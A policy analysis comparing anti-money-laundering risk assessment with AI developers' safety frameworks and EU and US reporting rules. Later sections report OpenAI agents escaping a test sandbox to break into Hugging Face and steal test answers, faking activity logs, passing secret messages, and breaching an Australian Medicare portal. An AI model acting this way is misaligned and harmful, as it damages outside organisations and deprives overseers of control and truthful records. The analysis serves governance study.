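Better risk ratings would do little good if the precautions based on them did not work. In *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, Nazzari and Reuter (2025) reviewed AML as a whole and found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive, although the system has become more comprehensive and intrusive. They blamed governments that did not implement important parts of the system, banks that repeatedly failed to meet their obligations, and weak supervision. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) gives the example of the United States, which promoted AML abroad but did not fully include lawyers and real estate professionals in its own rules.

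The review puts the worldwide cost at "surely in the hundreds of billions of dollars". In Maryland Today's *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*, Reuter called the results "somewhere between disappointing and wretched". Even large fines may not deter banks, since the review found that fines for AML failures, if anything, raised share prices, perhaps because investors were relieved to see a case end.

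AML's defenders can reply that nobody can measure laundering well enough to know whether it has declined, and that there might be far more of it without the controls. A lack of evidence for success therefore does not prove failure. Nazzari and Reuter also found that the system helps police build cases against criminal enterprises. But The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) reported the FATF's own finding that strong compliance did not necessarily reduce illegal activity. Nobody has shown that AML ratings lead to less crime, so AI regulators who borrow the method cannot cite a record of success.

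### A language model for Papua New Guinea

A 2026 trial in Papua New Guinea used AI to address the reliance on expert opinion and the lack of a common measure, two of the weaknesses that Ferwerda and Reuter had identified. Chevis's *The Age of Digital National AML Risk Assessments Has Arrived* describes the system, Neon, which he and colleagues at the University of New South Wales built for the country's financial intelligence unit with Australian government funding.

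Neon runs a language model in a closed environment to keep confidential data from leaking. The model extracts details from suspicious activity reports, such as the offence, the companies and the sectors involved. The system combines these with company registers and other data, then ranks everything by the total amount of money in the reports. The team based this approach on Ferwerda and Reuter's work. In one chart, companies came out about 17 times as significant as the construction sector and 240 times as significant as law firms. Neon can also flag transactions that banks apparently should have reported but did not.

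A reader of the article objected that many of the reports are unverified, so Neon might show what banks find suspicious rather than what criminals do. Chevis agreed this was a good point and replied that Neon compares every report with other records, such as police reports, while human analysts have time to check only a few this way. He added that the team was still improving how it judges credibility. He called the model "pretty good so far" at extracting details but gave no error rate.

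Even if every report were accurate, Neon's ranking would need to be compared with a base rate. Companies may appear in large reports because they make most large payments, and law firms may rank low because banks rarely recognize what they do. Chevis considers a system based on large volumes of data "inarguably more reliable" than expert opinion, but that depends on the risk. If no bank report or other record mentions a laundering method, Neon has no amount to count, but an expert might still recognize that criminals could use it.

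## How Anthropic and OpenAI raised safeguards without proof of danger

AI developers have no past cases to count when they assess whether a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, so they test what the model can do before releasing it and use their safety frameworks to match the results to safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not show that the model was below a weapons-related threshold. Two months later, OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its users, though neither company had proof that its model was dangerous.

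### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required each model to meet the safeguards of an AI Safety Level (ASL). Until then, all of Anthropic's models had operated at ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. An undergraduate science degree counted as a basic technical background.

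The policy put the burden on Anthropic to show that a model was safe. To keep a notably more capable model at ASL-2, Anthropic had to identify the most likely routes to serious harm and provide strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It had to test versions without safety training, because an attacker might get around that training. It also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. If it could not make this case, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

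The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Before a release, they had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. In a footnote, Anthropic said it expected a long period in which it could not show that its models were close to the threshold but also could not rule out the risk.

### What the tests of Claude Opus 4 found

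In its report on the model's testing, Anthropic distinguished tests that can rule out a capability from tests that can show the model has it. Anthropic relied mostly on the first kind because the second usually requires trials with people.

Anthropic ran one trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, a ratio of 2.53. For the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, the ratio was 1.70. Every participant made critical errors.

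Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out ASL-3. This was reasonable with such small groups, because the same score for Opus 4 would have given a ratio of about 2.9 if the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%. The trial was also poorly suited to proving danger, because even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4, short of the 5 that marked significant risk, though Anthropic had an alternative limit based on raw scores.

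Other results were mixed. On two long virology exercises, a score below 50% would have ruled out the capability and one above 80% would have pointed to ASL-3. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists thought the model substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but that its mistakes would still have stopped many attackers. A multiple-choice virology test was no longer informative because Anthropic's previous model had already outscored the human experts.

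Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without deciding whether it had reached the threshold. It released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

### The ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the safeguards ready before a model clearly needed them and expected to improve them through use. The most important safeguards were classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous content. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

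The classifiers mainly target "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's advisers thought an attacker would need help many times over a long project, so blocking single facts mattered less. The company also monitored conversations afterwards, exempted some vetted organizations from the blocks, and paid researchers who found jailbreaks.

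Anyone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, could run it without any of these protections. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls against such theft. One limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, which would slow the theft of a file as large as the weights.

Anthropic kept the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

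### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that new risks may require significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

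OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. In July 2025 the group recommended treating ChatGPT agent as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the system met the definition of High.

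The tests supported that description. ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. It did no better than previous models on a set of virology troubleshooting questions. Seven outside experts, who each spent three to five hours with it, thought it could reduce days of research to minutes. But they expected novices to need laboratory skills too, and found errors that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

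Some low scores were weak evidence of safety. During two tests by the biosecurity group SecureBio, the system began answering after one brief step instead of carrying out long searches, and its performance dropped.

OpenAI justified its decision by arguing that its previous models were already close to High and that several small improvements could together take a model over the threshold. An assessor who compares each product only with the one before it can miss such a change, as Commonwealth Bank may have done when it replaced its ATMs. According to Fortune (2025), one OpenAI researcher thought releasing the system without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

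OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two monitors that cover all the system's traffic. The first identifies conversations about biology, and the second checks whether the content is dangerous. On deliberately difficult examples, the second monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI can also ban users and, in extreme cases, notify the police.

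### A trigger without a threat rating

AML assessors use "capability" to mean what criminals can do, which is part of the threat. Anthropic and OpenAI measured the capabilities of their own models, which are closer to what AML calls a vulnerability. When designing their tests, both companies studied how attackers might behave, but neither had to find an attempted attack, or estimate how many people wanted to carry one out, before adding safeguards.

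The European Commission's formula can also give a high rating to a product that nobody has abused, but it gives threat a weight of 40%. The developers' approach is better suited to a catastrophe that has never occurred, because the first attacker may be unknown to the police and the safeguards have to be in place before that person uses the model. But with this approach, developers may restrict useful research to guard against something almost nobody wants to do.

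The FATF lets countries leave an emerging risk unscored until it becomes "critical enough", but Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards whenever the company could not determine whether a model needed them.

This rule helps only with capabilities for which a developer has set a threshold. OpenAI sets a threshold only if a capability could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI puts some other dangers, such as a model that deliberately performs badly on safety tests, in "research categories". These categories resemble the FATF's horizon scan, although OpenAI attaches a possible response to each.

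### How the frameworks have changed

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy it had used for Opus 4. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to restrict a model's release and pause the training of more capable models if it could not provide the required safeguards. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers do not, though it can still choose to pause.

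Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons: its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, governments had been slow to act, and a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards Anthropic had envisaged for the most capable models. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), the company added that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

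Anthropic has kept the threshold that applied to Opus 4 but narrowed it slightly. It now covers chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, but no longer radiological or nuclear ones. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

The threshold for automated AI research rose much more. A model used to reach it if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Now the model must be able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress must roughly double in speed, plausibly because of automation. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had reported that ruling out the old threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult". The timing looks bad, but Anthropic also added an earlier trigger, which applies when it is plausible that AI systems with access to sensitive assets could commit catastrophic sabotage.

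In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) described this as no longer treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI reasoned that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies lay with society as a whole. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to the research categories, partly because fully studying them requires classified information.

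In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that by August the company was rewriting the framework because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" and tests meant to give a warning before a model reaches them. In September 2025, the company added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework. The two companies thus disagreed about whether their frameworks should cover much the same danger.

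| Developer and version | Weapons threshold | Required or planned response | Notable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Ended its unconditional commitment to pause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help to novices, compared with 2021 tools | Sufficient safeguards before release | Dropped persuasion |
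| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help that lets people with limited resources cause severe harm | An approved safety case (a written argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough) before general release | Added harmful manipulation |

Competition affects all three companies' safeguards. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but it must say so publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether other developers did.

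### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. It announced the pause in August, along with new security rules, following a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Under one of the rules, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring software must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or test. Like Anthropic's 2025 policy, the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

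Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios.

Axios also reported in August that the two companies were taking measures such as releasing models first to selected partners or delaying some releases, but that neither was stopping.

Unlike the 2025 decisions, which were based on test results, OpenAI's new rules followed a real incident. The rules also apply during training and testing, so OpenAI can act before a model is ready for release. But staff can respond only to activity that the monitoring software detects. Fortune noted research showing that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, does not always reflect its real goals. OpenAI said it knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in their chain of thought.

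### Companies that grade themselves

Developers write their own thresholds, choose the tests and can revise both. Banks also rate their own risks, but supervisors can inspect them, and the authorities eventually punished HSBC and Commonwealth Bank.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025, about a week before it released Opus 4. The old standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, a group that includes any employee with continuing access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it excluded some of the people best placed to steal a model, just before the company had to meet the standard. That month, the essay *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused the company of a wider retreat.

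Outsiders also have trouble checking what developers report. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of OpenAI's launch, called the company's security standard vague and argued that outsiders could not disprove a claim to have met it. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg asked whether tests like those behind the ASL-3 decision show much about an amateur's real chances of making a biological weapon.

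The companies' defenders can point out that Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to build better classifiers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who helped devise such policies in 2023, described such pressure as one of their original goals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI's precautionary rating and its use of outside testers. Thresholds also need revising as developers learn more, and rules written for the chatbots of 2023 were unlikely to suit systems that can use computers by themselves.

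Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and some must undergo outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review and must approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomed the reports but noted that they still depended largely on what Anthropic chose to disclose. It thought honesty about a company's limits was better than promises the company would not keep, but feared that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

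A revision is easiest to defend if the company explains it publicly and makes it before knowing which models the change will affect. Anthropic publicly explained its February 2026 revision. Its May 2025 revision, which narrowed the security standard, is harder to defend because of its timing: the company was about to apply that standard for the first time. European and American laws now require some developers to publish safety frameworks, which makes it harder to change them quietly.

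### When no model can be ruled out

A rule that applies whenever a developer "cannot rule out" danger may eventually apply to every new model. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it treated the reasoning version as High in biology, again without definitive evidence. According to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, the company was planning in December 2025 as though new models could pose a high risk.

Anthropic calls its position a "zone of ambiguity". By February 2026, its models were passing most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

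Fixed baselines add to the problem. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic measured it against those of 2023. As ordinary models improve, more of them will exceed a fixed baseline, much as inflation has pushed more cash deposits above the $10,000 US reporting threshold. But if developers moved the baseline forward each year, each model would look only slightly more helpful than the last, and they would miss the gradual accumulation that worried OpenAI. A fixed baseline is therefore better for judging total risk, even though it no longer distinguishes new models from one another.

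A rule that covers every frontier model may still be worthwhile if the safeguards impose little burden. Banks verify the identity of every customer, including those they do not suspect. Anthropic reported that its classifiers added only moderate computing costs and affected a narrow range of requests, and it later judged the cost of ASL-3 to the company reasonable.

This defense is much weaker for the highest thresholds. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at the Critical threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A developer that had to stop whenever it could not rule out that a model had reached this threshold would be under great pressure to accept weak evidence of safety or change the threshold. Anthropic revised its policy partly because it doubted it could meet the policy's highest requirements alone.

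Developers could reduce the ambiguity by stating beforehand which results would justify removing safeguards. Opus 4 scored below the 2.8 threshold in the human trial, but Anthropic did not consider that sufficient. Anthropic may well have been right, but an outsider could not have predicted its decision from the published threshold.

### How employees can report problems

Tests and reviews also depend on employees willing to report bad news. Senior people at Danske Bank received a whistleblower's report but did not investigate it properly. Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal channels for such warnings.

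OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff could report them anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting and retaliation, which added reporting channels and a way to ask informally about possible violations.

An internal channel is of limited use if the people who receive the warning want to release the model. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the same officer received reports of violations and helped decide on releases.

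Employees can also talk to the outside experts who test a model, but may not know what they are allowed to say. Developers have legitimate reasons to protect some information, including test details that might help an attacker. If the rules are unclear, employees may avoid discussing anything sensitive, and the experts lose one way to learn about problems that the formal reports leave out.

US law protects banks and their staff from liability when they report a suspicion, and it specifies who may receive the report. AI developers could agree with each evaluator, before testing begins, on what researchers may share and with whom. A researcher could then share a worrying result without guessing whether that would break a company rule.

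## European and American rules on assessing and reporting frontier AI risk

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own thresholds and could revise them, but new laws limit that freedom. Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of the most capable models to assess foreseeable risks. In January 2026, California began requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Developers still do most of the assessing. The laws also require them to report some incidents, but when OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' computers in 2026, it was often unclear whether the reporting rules applied.

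### How the EU code turns a possible harm into a decision

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects on health, safety or society, so a developer cannot dismiss a risk just because nobody has observed the harm.

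The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show some other way that it complies. Signatories follow four steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** The developer lists the systemic risks its model could pose, using evidence such as past incidents and near misses, and writes scenarios for them.
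2. **Analyze them.** It tests the model, consults other evidence such as forecasts and expert interviews, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".
3. **Set risk tiers.** It defines measurable levels of risk, based at least partly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.
4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** It compares the model with the tiers and leaves a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model, and then assess it again.

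Every signatory must consider four risks, whatever its own analysis finds:

- Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents
- Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- Harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework in April 2025, but as a signatory it must still assess manipulation.

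The unreached tier is the most useful part of the code for risks that have not materialized. Unlike the FATF with stablecoins, a signatory has to define the next danger level before any of its models reaches it and estimate when one will. But each developer chooses where to set that level, so two companies could set very different tiers for the same risk.

### Reports before release and after an incident

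A signatory must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the EU market and run lighter tests at set points during development. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), before release the signatory must also send a report on the model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The code allows up to 15 more business days if the developer acts in good faith and sends an interim report. Banks must similarly assess new products before launch, but they don't normally have to send each assessment to a regulator.

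The code also requires outside evaluators to test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

For serious incidents, the deadline depends on the harm:

| Incident | First report due after the developer learns its model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
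| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

One weakness of the five-day rule is that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, which appear only in the voluntary code. The definition does cover the incidents in the other three rows. The law firm Latham & Watkins listed the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code left unanswered.

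The Commission has since published a reporting template. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the template states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This assurance is weaker than US banks' legal protection from liability.

### What the AI Office can enforce

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

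The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining these powers (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, a Commission spokesperson told reporters that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

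Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models gained access to outside organizations. The office had found that the documents the companies published voluntarily were insufficient.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company could argue that the exclusion covers an agent in an internal experiment, but the Commission could reply that the experiment stopped being internal when the agent reached someone else's server.

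### California's definition of catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

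- Give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- Carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- Evade the control of its developer or user

The definition can cover unprecedented harm, but it leaves out harm that builds up gradually. If criminals used a model to defraud 100,000 people of $20,000 each in separate scams, the $2 billion loss would not count as one catastrophe.

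Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage these risks. According to a California Assembly bill analysis, the law sets no standard for doing this and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they do it. But the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a company doesn't follow its published framework.

A company's own promises can therefore become legal obligations, which gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have broken the law by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

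SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*).

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

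In 2024 California nearly adopted an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047. Eight of the state's members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the bill would have required annual third-party audits and a way to shut models down, neither of which SB 53 requires.

### New York's 72 hours

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A March 2026 amendment brought it close to California's law and defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The two laws define a critical safety incident identically.

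New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This deadline is shorter than California's but starts later, so a company that takes a month to make that determination could report later than it would in California. Developers must also state in the report whether the incident involved internal use (IRMI).

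An office within New York's Department of Financial Services will run the system, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. The department also supervises banks' AML programs, so it has experience checking companies' assessments of their own risks. Large developers will help pay for the oversight, but the final law dropped earlier plans for third-party audits and whistleblower protections (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

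### Voluntary federal testing and Hassabis's proposal

The US federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed agencies to create a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model".

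Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models, and it creates no duty to report incidents. The designation depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model with dangerous biological capabilities could go uncovered. A separate federal center has voluntary agreements with major developers to test for biological and chemical risks as well, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

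In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed going further, with a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices US securities brokers under government oversight. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes that the body choose benchmarks for deciding which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first share those models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US.

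Industry would provide most of the money. This might let the body afford expert staff and enough computing power, but it would also make the body depend on the companies it tests. Hassabis wanted independent experts on the board and, eventually, tests that developers had not seen. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a federal agency that could block releases from the start, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis hoped his version would be operating before the end of the year (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)).

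### Where these duties differ from AML

| System | Who assesses the risk | Who checks | Does a government publish an overall rating? | What follows from a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML | Governments and firms | FATF evaluators and national supervisors | Often, for sectors and products | Extra checks and closer supervision |
| EU AI Act and code | The developer | The AI Office, with outside evaluators in most cases | No | More safeguards, or no release |
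| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The developer | State officials, without required audits | No | Whatever the developer's framework promises |
| June 2026 executive order | The NSA, for cyber capabilities only | No outside body | No, the process is classified | Voluntary early access for the government |
| Hassabis's proposal | The standards body, with federal agencies | The federal government | A "frontier" label, but no risk rating | Eventually, a test that the model must pass |

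None of the AI rules produces the equivalent of a national risk assessment. In AML, a bank that considers casinos low-risk must still take account of its government's view that they are high-risk. AI developers don't have to consider any comparable outside assessment of, for example, how serious the biological risk from frontier models is. The rules also don't require any authority to assess whether stronger safeguards at one company push malicious users to another.

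California's emergency office will report to the legislature and governor on the incidents it receives, leaving out sensitive information (Counsel Stack). These reports could start a shared assessment, but only if companies have incidents they must report.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this arrangement, arguing that governments risk locking in bad policy if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, assess the risks while officials verify what the companies report and gather evidence for later laws. That is a reasonable first step if officials can verify the claims. At an August hearing, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

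### The Hugging Face breach

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. The most serious was an attack on Hugging Face involving about 700 agents. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents built on two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

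Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the breach with the state laws' four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth has three conditions:

- The model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.
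- The way it happens shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might meet the first two conditions but that the third was the hardest to satisfy. On 10 August, a California emergency official told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

Later evidence strengthened the case for reporting. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that, according to Mission Local, found the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks much more like deception, although the state could still decide that the third condition was not met.

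A reporting rule should not depend on facts that only an investigation can reveal. US banks must report once they have reason to suspect a crime, but under the state AI laws, a developer may have to establish deception and a higher risk of catastrophe before it knows whether it must report.

In the EU, the code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the attack better. If it applied, OpenAI had to inform the AI Office within five days of learning that its models were involved. The dispute over internal testing makes even that obligation uncertain, and the AI Office could not impose fines until August.

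OpenAI filed an EU report on another incident, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was on time. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on a third incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv added that the law was not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

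### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It read public and non-public files, but investigators have found no evidence that it accessed personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used documents released to parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI thus took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to tell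 the victim.

Suppose OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the latest date consistent with the documents. The rules would have worked as follows:

| Rule | Was a report required? | Recipient | Deadline if it had applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Disputed | AI Office | 17 August |
| SB 53 | Apparently not, since nobody was injured and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI | California's emergency office | 27 August |
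| RAISE Act | No, not yet in force | New York's financial regulator | 72 hours after OpenAI determined that it was a critical safety incident |
| June executive order | No | None | None |

None of these rules would have required a report to Australia, which has no dedicated AI law. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "unacceptable" and ordered an urgent review. The government now plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

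The deadlines also start only when a developer discovers or confirms an incident, so the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach would not have counted toward them. Banks have a similar grace period for suspicion reports, but regulators can punish them separately for poor monitoring, as they punished Commonwealth Bank. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for monitoring agents, so a developer that monitors less carefully will have fewer incidents to report.

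### Proposals for wider reporting

OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen the law in August (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report anything likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected capability or a security failure, even if it does no harm. Their proposal would also cover unreleased models.

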